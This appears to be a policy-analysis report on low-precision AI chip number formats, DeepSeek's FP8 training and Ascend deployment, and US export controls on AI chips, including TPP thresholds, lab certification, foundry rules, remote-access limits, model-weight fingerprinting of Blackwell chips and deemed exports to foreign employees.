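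In MXFP4, the 4-bit format in that standard, 32 numbers share a factor that must be a power of two. NVIDIA's NVFP4 has blocks of 16 numbers, and each block's factor is an E4M3 number, which allows finer adjustment. If 0.7 is the largest number in its block, MXFP4 uses a factor of 0.125 and stores 0.7 as 6 × 0.125 = 0.75. NVFP4 can use a factor of about 0.117, which gives 0.703. (NVFP4 also applies one more factor to the whole table, which this example leaves out.)

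The shared factors take up 8 bits per block. *Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalog of number formats, therefore puts the storage per number at 4.25 bits for MXFP4 and 4.5 bits for NVFP4. BIS's definition of bit length doesn't mention shared factors, and the natural reading is that both formats have a bit length of 4. According to *Search Your Block Floating Point Scales!* (2026), Blackwell's circuits work on the 4-bit values without first expanding them into a longer format. But someone could argue for counting all the stored bits, which would raise the B300's score to 67,500 in NVFP4.

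Counting FP4 as 4 or 4.5 bits makes no difference for the B300, which is far above every threshold. But a chip with an FP4 speed of 5,000 would score 20,000 at 4 bits and 22,500 at 4.5, on either side of the January 2026 limit of 21,000. BIS could specify which bit length to use by adding one sentence to the technical notes.

Bit length is also only a rough guide to what a format can do. *Golden Ruler* points out that the same 4-bit patterns stand for different values in MXFP4 and NVFP4 because their scaling factors differ. *FP8 versus INT8 for efficient deep learning inference* (2023) found that FP8 multiply-accumulate circuits were 50 to 180 percent less efficient than those for 8-bit integers, and concluded that integers were better for running most models. But when Micikevicius and colleagues converted a trained 6.7-billion-parameter language model, perplexity rose from 8.51 to 10.29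 with 8-bit integers and stayed about the same with the FP8 format E4M3. TPP gives FP8 and 8-bit integers the same weight, although they differ in circuit efficiency and accuracy.

A chip can also benefit from FP4 without being able to multiply in it. IFP notes that an H200 can keep a model's parameters in FP4 and convert them to FP8 for the arithmetic. A 70-billion-parameter model then takes up about 37 GB in MXFP4 instead of 70 GB in FP8. For a single user, the H200's limit rises from 69 tokens per second to about 129, while its TPP stays the same.

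### How the format changes national estimates

IFP estimates that without exports or smuggling, the American advantage in new computing power for 2026 would be 21 to 49 times. The range is wide mainly because the low figure uses the FP8 speed of Blackwell chips and the high figure uses their FP4 speed. An earlier IFP report that used TPP arrived at 31 times, which falls in between because TPP counts an FP4 operation as half an FP8 operation.

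The choice of format therefore changes the American lead by a factor of 2.3 for the same chips. FP8 was the better basis for comparing chips for training when IFP wrote, and FP4 is more relevant to companies that run models in it.

The choice of number format also changes how much older chips appear to contribute within one company. In June 2025, xAI's Colossus site had 200,000 Hopper chips (H100s and H200s) and 30,000 GB200 chips. IFP calculated that the Hoppers supplied over 70 percent of the site's computing power at FP8. Counting the GB200s at 10,000 trillion FP4 operations per second would lower that share to 57 percent. Analysts will therefore prefer FP8 if they want to show that older chips still matter, or FP4 if they want to show that those chips are obsolete.

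### DeepSeek's FP8 training

DeepSeek's V3 is the best-documented case of a Chinese company using FP8 to get more out of restricted hardware. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), DeepSeek reports that no large open-source model had used FP8 for training before V3. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s.

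DeepSeek did most of the matrix multiplications in FP8. It used longer formats for the more sensitive parts of the model, including the attention calculations, which relate each token to the others, and the master copy of the parameters. The engineers made two main changes to the standard method.

DeepSeek scaled values in much smaller groups, with one factor for every 128 activations and one for every 128-by-128 square of parameters. When a whole table shares one factor, a single unusually large value forces the factor down, and many small values become zero. The smaller groups each had a narrower range to cover, so the engineers could use the more precise E4M3 everywhere, including for gradients. When they tried square groups for gradients as well, training broke down on a 16-billion-parameter test model.

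The other change compensated for a weakness in the chip. A matrix multiplication adds up thousands of products, and DeepSeek found that the H800's FP8 circuits kept only about 14 bits of the running total. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the largest error was nearly 2 percent. The engineers therefore moved the partial total to the chip's ordinary arithmetic units after every 128 products and added the partial totals together there in 32 bits. TPP does not account for the number of bits kept in the running total, although in this case that number helped determine whether FP8 was usable for training.

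To check accuracy, DeepSeek trained two smaller models in both FP8 and BF16, a 16-bit format that covers a wide range of values. One had 16 billion parameters and the other about 230 billion, and DeepSeek trained each on roughly a trillion tokens. The FP8 loss, the error that training reduces, stayed within 0.25 percent of the BF16 loss. DeepSeek considered this well within the random variation between runs. The comparison does not cover the full model, which is almost three times the size of the larger test model.

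The full training of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million H800 GPU hours. DeepSeek estimated the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU hour and excluding earlier research and experiments.

It is hard to say how much of the efficiency of DeepSeek's training came from FP8. The main stage of training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, assuming six operations per token for each parameter in use. It used 2.664 million chip-hours, so each chip averaged about 340 trillion operations per second, which is 17 percent of the H800's FP8 peak and 35 percent of its 16-bit peak. A well-run 16-bit cluster might have reached a similar speed, though probably not on this model, which needs a lot of communication between chips. DeepSeek set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing blocks for moving data. Using only a fraction of the parameters for each token saved far more arithmetic than FP8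 could.

### Formats for Chinese chips

When DeepSeek released V3.1 in August 2025, it said the model used a "UE8M0 FP8 scale" designed for the next generation of Chinese chips, but it did not name a chipmaker. Geopolitechs' *A Single Sentence From DeepSeek Sends Chinese Chip Stocks Soaring* reported that more than 2,800 Chinese stocks rose, though a number format alone can hardly explain so broad a rise. Fortune (2025) interpreted the announcement as a sign of resilience against US export controls. Analysts quoted in Jiang's *DeepSeek’s ‘UE8M0 FP8’ innovation seen as boost for China’s AI self-sufficiency* saw a new level of coordination between Chinese model developers and chipmakers.

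The technical change was modest. UE8M0 is the format of the scaling factor, while the parameters are still in FP8. The name means unsigned, with eight exponent bits and no mantissa bits, so the factor can only be a power of two. Multiplying by a power of two only changes the exponent, which takes simpler circuits than a full multiplication. The format saves little memory. Even if the old factor took 32 bits, the saving is less than 0.2 bits per number in a group of 128.

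The idea of using power-of-two scaling factors came from outside China. The open MX standard had used them since 2023, and Blackwell chips support that standard. DeepSeek had already used them for some of V3's activations. By choosing a published format that was cheap to build into chips, DeepSeek made it easier for any chipmaker to run its models efficiently.

Huawei's current chip, the Ascend 950DT, supports FP8. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* gives the chip's dense FP8 speed as about 1,034 trillion operations per second, which makes its score about 8,270. According to the same article, the chip has no competitive FP4 speed.

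Huawei has its own 4-bit format, HiFloat4, which *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) describes as a research format. Each block of 64 numbers shares 32 bits of scaling information, arranged in three levels, so each number takes 4.5 bits, the same as in NVFP4. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) explains that a processing unit on an Ascend chip can handle one block at a time, while NVFP4 would need four blocks and more multipliers for the same work. The paper cites an estimate that HiFloat4 uses about 10 percent less power than NVFP4, but its own experiments did not measure power or speed. It claims no such advantage over MXFP4, so Huawei could probably have used that open format with little extra circuitry.

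On December 1, 2026, DeepSeek released the software it uses to run models on Ascend chips. *国产算力换挡提速*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, gives DeepSeek's figures from live traffic on the 950DT. With prompts averaging 98,000 tokens, the typical wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each user then received 138 tokens per second. *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1*, a Taiwanese newspaper report from 聯合新聞網, notes that the code is openly licensed but that a complete online service needs further components, such as a system for storing the key-value cache.

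According to TecnoAndroid, Huawei's 950DT writes responses at about 30 percent of the speed of NVIDIA's GB200 and reads prompts at about a third of the GB200's speed. Its peak at FP8 is about a fifth of the 5,000 teraflops that IFP gives for the GB200, but it has half the memory bandwidth, which matters more than peak compute when a model is writing. DeepSeek's software engineers also raised the card's writing speed from 2,469 to about 6,800 tokens per second.

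### What a published format is worth to a latecomer

A published format saves latecomers from inventing their own and makes existing models easier to run on new hardware. DeepSeek could start from an encoding that NVIDIA, Arm and Intel had already tested on large models. Keeping the encoding secret would have delayed DeepSeek only slightly, however, because anyone with an H100 could easily extract it and NVIDIA's customers needed to know it.

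The format also does little to close the gap in hardware. NVIDIA's H100 had FP8 circuits in 2022. Huawei's 950DT, four years later, uses the same public encoding but has about half the H100's FP8 speed. Halving the length of the numbers doubles the speed of whatever chip a company can build, so a company with better factories gains more speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues also consider it implausible that numbers can keep getting shorter, so a latecomer can't keep gaining speed this way for long.

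Much of what DeepSeek added was know-how about using the format, such as how to group the numbers and how often to move the running total. It published those methods and released its FP8 multiplication code, so American companies can use them too. The MX standard also leaves some of the arithmetic to each chipmaker, so two chips that both support MXFP4 can give different answers. *CertiSum* (2026), a paper on making 4-bit training give identical results on different chips, notes that the standard does not fix the precision of the running total, the rounding or the order of the additions.

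Shared formats may matter more for competition between chipmakers than for speed. A Chinese developer has one less reason to stay with NVIDIA if Huawei also supports the format its model uses. But DeepSeek still had to adapt its software for matrix multiplication, attention and communication between chips before it could move heavy traffic to Huawei's cards.

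## Checking declared performance and counting it across data centers

A seller who declared a TPP of 20,000 for a chip that really scores 30,000 could get the easier license review of January 2026, which stops at 21,000. BIS can't test every chip itself, so it makes companies along the supply chain declare facts to it or to one another:

| Who declares | What | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Exporter seeking the easier review for China | The chip's performance and the number shipped to US customers | BIS |
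| Chip designer with "authorized" status | Its identity and the chips it orders | The factory, which reports to BIS every quarter |
| Foreign data center | How it checks who owns and controls its customers | Its chip supplier |
| Supplier of a US-owned data center in Malaysia or four other countries | The recipient, product, TPP and quantity | BIS, every month |

### Laboratory tests before export

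An exporter who wants case-by-case review has to give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) five performance figures. For an H200, they would be a TPP of 15,824, memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB per second, 141 GB of memory in the package, interconnect bandwidth of 1,028 GB per second, and peak power of about 700 watts. The interconnect figure is the sum of NVLink's 900 GB per second and PCIe's 128, because BIS counts traffic in both directions over every connection that leaves the package.

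An independent laboratory then tests the chips. It must be headquartered in the United States, test the chips there, and not be controlled by any company from a D:5 country or Macau. It can't own a stake in the exporter, the buyer or anyone else in the deal, or gain from the sale except through its fee. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. An exporter using that laboratory then loses the easier review until it finds another and tells BIS.

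The exporter chooses the laboratory and presumably pays it, so a laboratory that rejects many shipments may lose business. The ban on ownership stakes doesn't remove this incentive to approve shipments, though the threat of disqualification may offset it. BIS also plans to check exporters' declarations itself.

The laboratory can test a representative sample from each batch, and BIS sets no minimum sample size. If the exporter has understated the speed of every chip of a model, testing a single chip may be enough to reveal it. A few faster chips hidden in a batch are much harder to find. If 1 percent of the chips are faster than declared, a random sample of 50 will miss them all about 60 percent of the time. The laboratory would need to test about 300 chips to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

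The laboratory certifies that the exporter's description is accurate, including that the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity are at or below the declared figures. The exporter must send BIS the certificate before the chips leave the country.

Compliance with an upper limit on TPP is hard to confirm because TPP is a theoretical maximum. A timing test can show that a declared peak is too low, but it can't rule out that the chip could run faster than it did in the test. The H800 card that Luo and colleagues tested has a peak of 756.5 teraFLOPS and never got above about 728. If its seller had declared a peak of 730, the card would have passed all their speed tests. A laboratory therefore also has to establish how many processing blocks are active, how many operations each can do per cycle, and how fast the clock can run. Accuracy matters most for a chip like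 AMD's MI325X, whose TPP is just below the limit.

Many of the exporter's other declarations are about people, and a chip laboratory can't check them. The exporter has to describe the buyer's physical security and customer checks, and list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that the buyer won't pass models trained on the chips to users the license doesn't cover.

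### What a chip factory must presume

A factory has to decide whether a chip is restricted before shipping the first one, often with little more to go on than what the customer tells it. The Bureau of Industry and Security found that contracts could forbid factories to analyze a customer's design files, and that the files were a poor guide to a chip's speed. Another company might do the packaging, mounting the dies and memory together as a finished chip. A customer could therefore order dies with modest performance from the factory and have a packager combine them into a restricted product.

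In 2023, BIS told factories to be suspicious of products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that AI chips use. It later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also meet the thresholds in ECCN 3A090.

The case of Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, almost certainly prompted the foundry due diligence rule that BIS issued in January 2025. Reuters reported in October 2024 that TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo after a chip it had made for the company turned up in a Huawei AI processor. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. BIS named no company in the rule, but it wrote that the risk of designers misrepresenting their chips was "not hypothetical".

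Under that rule, a factory or packager must presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centers. "Advanced" covers chips made with a 16/14-nanometer or newer process, or with non-planar transistors, so the presumption also applies to most modern phone processors. Originally, a company could rebut it in any of three ways:

1. BIS has approved or authorized the designer. The approved list began with 33 companies, including NVIDIA, AMD and Apple. Authorized designers come from Taiwan or certain allied countries and agree to the quarterly reports. Since April 13, 2026, a company can have authorized status only for the 180 days after it applies for approval.
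2. The factory packages the chip itself, outside the D:5 countries and Macau, and attests that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. A packager on BIS's approved list attests to the same count. That list began with 24 companies, including TSMC.

For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. An approved designer must still obey the thresholds, but TSMC can rely on NVIDIA's figures when it classifies a chip like the H100.

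BIS chose the transistor count because a factory can estimate it without studying the design. The factory multiplies the die's area by the number of transistors its process can fit per square millimeter. If the process fits 100 million, a die of 250 square millimeters counts as 25 billion transistors and passes, but two such dies in one package count as 50 billion and fail.

BIS considers a chip below the transistor limit very unlikely to be an advanced AI chip, but a quarter of an H100 could pass even though its performance density would put it in 3A090.a. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, so a quarter of one would have about 20 billion.

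The November 2026 rule closed that gap for the designers that most concern BIS. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a transistor count no longer rebuts the presumption if the designer or its ultimate parent is in Country Group D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in one of the five newly controlled countries. Such a designer generally has to be approved or authorized. Chinese companies can't be either, so a Chinese designer of phone chips now appears to have no way to rebut the presumption. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers too, since they can't become authorized and many won't yet be approved.

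### The abandoned limits on whole countries

A correctly declared chip can still serve Chinese users from a data center in another country. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as the United States tightened its controls on China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Chinese companies couldn't legally buy the best chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in nearby countries.

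The Biden administration tried to manage this by limiting how many chips most countries could import. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or the AI Diffusion Rule, required a license for advanced chips worldwide and also controlled some AI models. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes three groups of countries. Companies in 18 allied countries could import without limit, unless they had a parent company in an embargoed country. BIS would presumptively deny licenses for Macau and 23 countries under arms embargoes. Each remaining country would get a default allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, and could double it by making security commitments to the United States.

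Small orders were exempt from the license requirement. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) gives the limit as 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year, equivalent to 1,700 H100s.

In May 2025, amid protests from industry and US allies, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The country limits would have restricted a Malaysian hospital's chips as much as those of a data center serving Beijing. The November 2026 rule instead counts the computing power that Chinese companies receive, wherever the chips are.

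### Aggregate TPP

Since November 19, 2026, a supplier has needed a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center in any foreign country if it knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered there. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP scores of the controlled chips these companies can access.

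The exact limit for H100s is 758 chips, which total 11,994,592 TPP. For NVIDIA's B300, it is 200.

An operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing the chips among several buildings. Sites count together if a network links them so that they share resources and workloads as a single pool. Suppose an operator has one site in Japan and another in South Korea, and rents H100s at both to Chinese companies:

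| Site | H100s rented to Chinese companies | Aggregate TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 500 | 7,912,000 |
| South Korea | 300 | 4,747,200 |
| Both | 800 | 12,659,200 |

Neither site exceeds the threshold on its own, but if the two are linked, the operator is 42 chips over it, and a supplier who knows this needs a license to send more. The result is the same whether one Chinese company rents all 800 chips or ten share them. Chips that the operator rents to a Japanese bank don't count, unless the bank is using them on a Chinese company's behalf. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

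WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low, at less than half the AI Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders. The threshold would still allow serious work. DeepSeek trained V3 in the equivalent of about 57 days on an H800 cluster with a total of 32.4 million TPP. At the same efficiency, 758 H100s could train it in about five months.

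The threshold also measures computing speed, not the total amount of computing. A Chinese company that rents 800 H100s for a week is over the limit, while one that rents 700 for a year is under it and gets about 45 times as much computing.

### What suppliers and data centers must find out

The supplier has to learn how a foreign data center checks its customers, including whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau owns or controls them, directly or indirectly. Holland & Knight and WilmerHale both read the rule as presuming that the supplier knows of the forbidden use if the data center can't or won't provide enough information.

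The duty extends to the customer's own customers. BIS counts access for a company outside the D:5 countries if that company trains models for a Chinese company, helps train them, or provides models to it. A supplier may therefore have to ask the operator of a data center in Japan what a Japanese customer's clients do.

If a data center operator starts providing Chinese companies with more than the threshold after the chips arrive, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a license, even if another company imported the chips. Operators that were already providing that much before the rule came out have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to obtain a license. BIS reviews applications case by case.

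BIS exempts computing power that data centers provide only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online store or videos on a social network. The system may only rank, filter or suggest existing content, and the supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS. A Chinese video company could rent thousands of H100s on these terms, but it would lose the exemption if it also used them to train a chatbot. Because the same chips can do both jobs, someone has to monitor what the customer runs on them.

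The license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of how the chips will be used, and its exemption for US companies depends on the supplier's monthly reports. BIS will judge applications partly by how well each country controls its own exports and cooperates with US enforcement. The Vanguard USA reported that the Commerce Department could also impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion.

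### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS announced the rule during a scandal at NVIDIA. TechCrunch, as cited by The Vanguard USA, reported that Jensen Huang had resigned days earlier amid a controversy over an alleged Chinese spy linked to Megaspeed, an NVIDIA customer. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* (2026) identifies Megaspeed as a cloud company based in Singapore. Huang was therefore no longer chief executive when he submitted his December statement to the Senate. BIS didn't mention the scandal in its announcement.

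In its announcement, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

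The legal dispute is about whether BIS can regulate a service. The Export Control Reform Act lets it control exports, reexports and transfers of items, but a customer who rents an H100 over the internet never receives the chip. BIS had long advised that providing computing power was not subject to the EAR, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote access. Congress has not passed the bill, and WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of the rule without it.

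BIS has the better argument when a supplier is about to ship new chips, because export rules have long restricted goods according to their intended use. Its position is weaker when the chips are already in place and the operator signs a Chinese customer, because no chips move and BIS has to call the new contract a transfer. WilmerHale also points out that BIS doesn't identify which prohibition existing data centers would violate if they continued without a license.

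Since October 2023, the EAR have required a license for exports "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now maintains that this requirement always covered chips for a foreign data center where a Chinese company was the only remote user or used more than half the computing power. It advises companies that broke the requirement to report themselves. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* ridicules the idea that the ban had existed unnoticed for three years, and Morrison Foerster calls the agency's assertions about earlier deployments contestable. A company that followed the old cloud guidance has a reasonable defense but may not want to test it in court.

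### Traces of chips in published models

Even with all these declarations, US officials may not learn which chips a Chinese developer has used. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (November 12, 2026), by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, presented a way to get evidence from the models themselves. It found signs of Blackwell chips in six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. Selling Blackwell chips to China requires a license, and Unemployment Labs knew of no report that any of the companies had one.

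The method relies on the first step of training, when software fills the model with random-looking numbers calculated from a starting number called a seed. The chip divides this work among many parallel workers, and the number of workers depends on how many processing blocks the chip has. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* gives a simplified example from DePue, in which the first of 48 workers fills positions 1, 49 and 97, while the first of 40 workers puts the same numbers in positions 1, 41 and 81. The arrangement therefore indicates how many processing blocks the chip had.

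Training changes most of these numbers but leaves a few intact, such as those for symbols that never occur in the training text. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for any that reproduced the surviving numbers. The best match expected by chance was about 8 standard deviations above random variation, but the best matches for the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385. Two models fit the B200 or B300, which have 148 processing blocks, and four fit the GB200 or GB300, which have 152.

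DePue then ran the software on real chips. A B300 exactly reproduced 445 of the 469 rows of numbers selected from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and an H100 could not. With the older DeepSeek-V3, the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 failed, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

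This is strong evidence of which chip generated the starting numbers, but weaker evidence of which chips trained the model. A developer could create the numbers on one chip and train on others. AMD's MI300X can also reproduce the Blackwell layouts if its owner switches off about half of its processing units. DePue ruled that out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and considers it very unlikely for the other five. The H800, H100 SXM and H200 all leave the same traces, so the method can't distinguish a chip that NVIDIA could once legally sell in China from one that it couldn't.

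By mid-November, no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, says that DePue had published his code and that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, whom he did not name, had confirmed the results.

The estimates of how many chips the developers used are much less certain. Unemployment Labs puts five of the training runs at roughly 500 to 3,000 Blackwell chips each. Its range for Moonshot's Kimi K3 alone is 1,000 to 8,000. The iXBT article gives 4,500 for Kimi K3, which suggests that DePue revised the figures. Even 500 chips at 40,000 TPP each would total 20 million TPP, so a developer that rented that many from one foreign data center would now put that data center over the threshold.

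The traces can't show whether anyone broke the law, because they don't reveal where the chips were or who owned them. The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) cites Tom's Hardware, which wrote on November 14 that it knew of no law against Chinese companies renting Blackwell chips abroad. Within two days, BIS published its view that some of these rentals had needed a license since 2023. Under that view, the legality of a past rental can depend on whether the Chinese customer used more than half of the data center's computing power, which a model's files don't record.

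The method works only on models whose developers publish the parameters, and it may not work on those for long. Now that DePue has explained it, a developer can hide the traces by creating the starting numbers on an older chip.

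## Controlled technology, published information and foreign employees

A Chinese company that can't get enough NVIDIA chips can try to design better chips of its own, which is much easier with help from people who have already designed such chips. The EAR therefore restrict some know-how as well as chips. An engineer can break the rules without leaving California by revealing restricted know-how in an email, on a phone call or in a drawing left open on a screen.

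### Which know-how the rules cover

Under the EAR, technology is information for developing, producing or using an item. It can be a drawing, a computer file, a spoken explanation or something a visitor sees on a factory tour. Development means all the work before regular production begins, including design research, circuit layouts and prototypes. Production includes manufacturing, assembly, inspection and testing.

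ECCN 3E001 covers technology for developing or producing the chips in 3A090 and other listed electronics, but not technology for using them. It can cover the H100's unpublished circuit layout, but not an AI company's private methods for running its models faster on H100s. The company may still need a license to share those methods with some Chinese organizations. Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China* explains that BIS's 2022 restrictions on supplying certain Chinese chip factories and supercomputers apply to any item subject to the EAR, even if it is not on the control list.

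Development and production know-how falls under 3E001 only if it is "required", which the EAR define as "peculiarly responsible" for reaching or exceeding the controlled performance. In the regulations' example, BIS controls a product that runs at 400 megahertz or more. Techniques A, B and C allow a manufacturer to reach 399 megahertz, and adding D and E gets it to 400. Only D and E are required, so under this test a company can share A, B and C without a license.

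The test is harder to apply to AI chips, because a designer can raise TPP by repeating the same circuit. If one block of multipliers has a TPP of 100, a chip with 50 of them scores 5,000, above the 4,800 threshold. An uncontrolled chip could use the same block design. The know-how that matters may be how to keep all 50 blocks supplied with data. A cautious company will treat the complete unpublished design of a controlled chip as controlled technology, and argue that a part is not controlled only when it needs to share that part.

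Know-how that a foreign company develops abroad is usually outside the EAR, but there are exceptions. One is in eCFR's *Regional stability*, the government's online text of the license requirements. As of June 2026, a company headquartered in China needed a license to send production files for a 3A090 chip from China to Malaysia if it had made the files with certain American design software.

### Published information and open research

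The first step in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (EAR) is to ask whether the EAR apply. They generally do not apply to published information, such as material on a public website, in a library, in a journal that anyone can subscribe to, or in a talk at an open conference. There are exceptions for some encryption software and for files that let a machine make a firearm.

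The EAR also exclude the results of fundamental research, which is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and whose researchers have not accepted limits on publication for commercial or security reasons. The work can take place in a company as well as a university. A sponsor may check a paper for its own confidential data or for patentable ideas, but if it can block publication, the results lose the exclusion. The exclusion also doesn't cover controlled technology used in the research. A university team that receives an unpublished NVIDIA layout still has to protect it, even if the team plans to publish its own findings.

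Publishing unclassified chip know-how does not require approval from BIS. Whoever has the right to release the information can decide to publish it, as NVIDIA and its partners did with the FP8 format. An employee usually can't decide this for an employer, and anyone who posts the company's chip layout online may be liable under trade secret law. The EAR's definition of published information depends on whether the public can get it, so on a literal reading even a leaked layout could count, but an engineer who leaked one to get around the export rules would be unwise to rely on that reading.

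Under these exclusions, NVIDIA could legally publish the H100's full layout, but would need a license to email it privately to one engineer in Shanghai. This causes little trouble in practice, because chip companies have strong commercial reasons to keep their designs secret. Those reasons offer much less protection when a company gains from openness, as Huawei did when it released the specification of the connection between its chips.

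### Foreign employees in the United States

Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States is a deemed export, which the EAR treat as an export to that person's country. Friling Law's *When Digital Access Becomes An Export* (2026) notes that a release can happen through visual inspection or a spoken or written exchange, so showing code on a shared screen can be enough.

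The relevant country is the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Someone born in China who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. US green card holders, refugees and people with asylum don't count as foreign persons, so the rule mainly concerns people on temporary visas. Buchalter (2026), a law firm, notes that an employer applying for an H-1B visa, the usual visa for skilled workers, must certify either that it needs no license to share technology with the worker or that it will get one before doing so.

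An employer usually doesn't need a license to share controlled AI chip technology with a foreign employee in the United States, because BIS exempts deemed exports from the license requirements for advanced computing items. The exemption covers the know-how in 3E001 for developing and producing 3A090 chips. BIS kept the exemption in October 2023 but asked for comments on how the controls should apply to deemed exports, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

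The exemption was still in force in June 2026, and the November rule probably didn't change it. The rule amended the paragraph just before the exemption, which sets the license requirements by country. But the Bureau of Industry and Security, Holland & Knight and Morrison Foerster don't mention foreign employees in their summaries of the changes. Ending the exemption would have affected American chip designers with Chinese staff on temporary visas, so they would probably have mentioned it. An employer should still check the current wording of section 742.6(a)(6)(iv) before relying on the exemption.

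Other controls still apply to foreign staff:

- ECCN 3E905 covers know-how for chips with gate-all-around transistors, a newer design in which the part that controls the current surrounds the channel on all sides. Employers need authorization to share it with nationals of countries in groups D:1 and D:5, including China. The H100 has an older type of transistor, so this entry doesn't cover its design.
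- Part of 3E001 covers know-how for the masks, or stencils, used with extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest chip patterns. The license requirement for D:1 and D:5 nationals exempts staff who already had their jobs on September 6, 2024.
- ECCN 3E002, an older entry, covers design know-how for some processor cores that do many calculations at once. The exemption for advanced computing doesn't extend to it, so a company designing AI chips has to check it separately.
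- Separate anti-terrorism and embargo rules can require a license for nationals of a few countries, such as Iran.

BIS added the first two of these controls in September 2024. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies*, BIS excluded some deemed exports to avoid disrupting research and development already under way. It also created a general license that lets employers share certain technology without applying each time, as long as they report to BIS every year.

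The same concern about research is the main argument for the exemption in advanced computing. American chip companies recruit worldwide. If a company had to wait months for a license to employ a good foreign engineer, it might hire someone else or keep the engineer away from its most important work. The engineer might then take a job in China sooner.

The argument against the exemption is that it removes the check at the point where BIS could most easily carry it out. An employer in California keeps records and has lawyers. If one of its engineers later moves to Shenzhen and explains the design to a Chinese company, that conversation may need a license, but BIS is unlikely to hear about it. A license requirement wouldn't stop an engineer with a license from moving to Shenzhen, though. It would mainly reduce the number of people who learn the design. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how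 many of the people excluded would have gone to Chinese chipmakers and how many would have spent their careers improving American chips. One possible compromise, as in BIS's 2024 rule, is to require licenses for a few new technologies and exempt most of the rest.

Employers can also release technology by giving staff access to files. In 2024 Boeing paid $51 million to settle 199 charges under the separate rules for military items. Some charges involved foreign employees and contractors who had downloaded controlled files from a company database. But Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* cites a 2011 BIS opinion that a cloud company that only stores a customer's files doesn't need deemed export licenses for foreign IT staff who can reach the customer's controlled data, because the cloud company is not the exporter.

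### Four cases

An NVIDIA salesperson can email the public H100 datasheet to Beijing because anyone can download it, so it is published information and the EAR don't apply. The salesperson can even send it to Huawei, which is on BIS's Entity List of foreign organizations that need a license to receive most items subject to the EAR. Sending Huawei a datasheet for an unreleased chip could require a license, even though the datasheet's speed and power figures would probably fall outside 3E001, since nobody could build the chip from them.

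Timings of H100 kernels, the small programs that run on the chip, can appear in a conference paper. They help people use the chip, not develop or produce it, so 3E001 doesn't cover them. Once the paper is public, the EAR don't apply to it. The authors can also send the draft to foreign co-authors, reviewers and conference organizers if they intend to publish it. If an NVIDIA engineer wants to add unpublished details of the circuits, the company must first agree to release them. Until it does, the engineer can't send those details to a co-author in Guangzhou, even in a draft.

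The third case is an unpublished circuit layout for the H100's successor, shown to a Chinese national on an H-1B visa in California:

1. The company keeps the layout secret, so it is not published information.
2. A layout is development technology. If it is responsible for the chip's controlled performance, it falls under 3E001.
3. Showing it on a screen releases it to a foreign person, so this is a deemed export to China.
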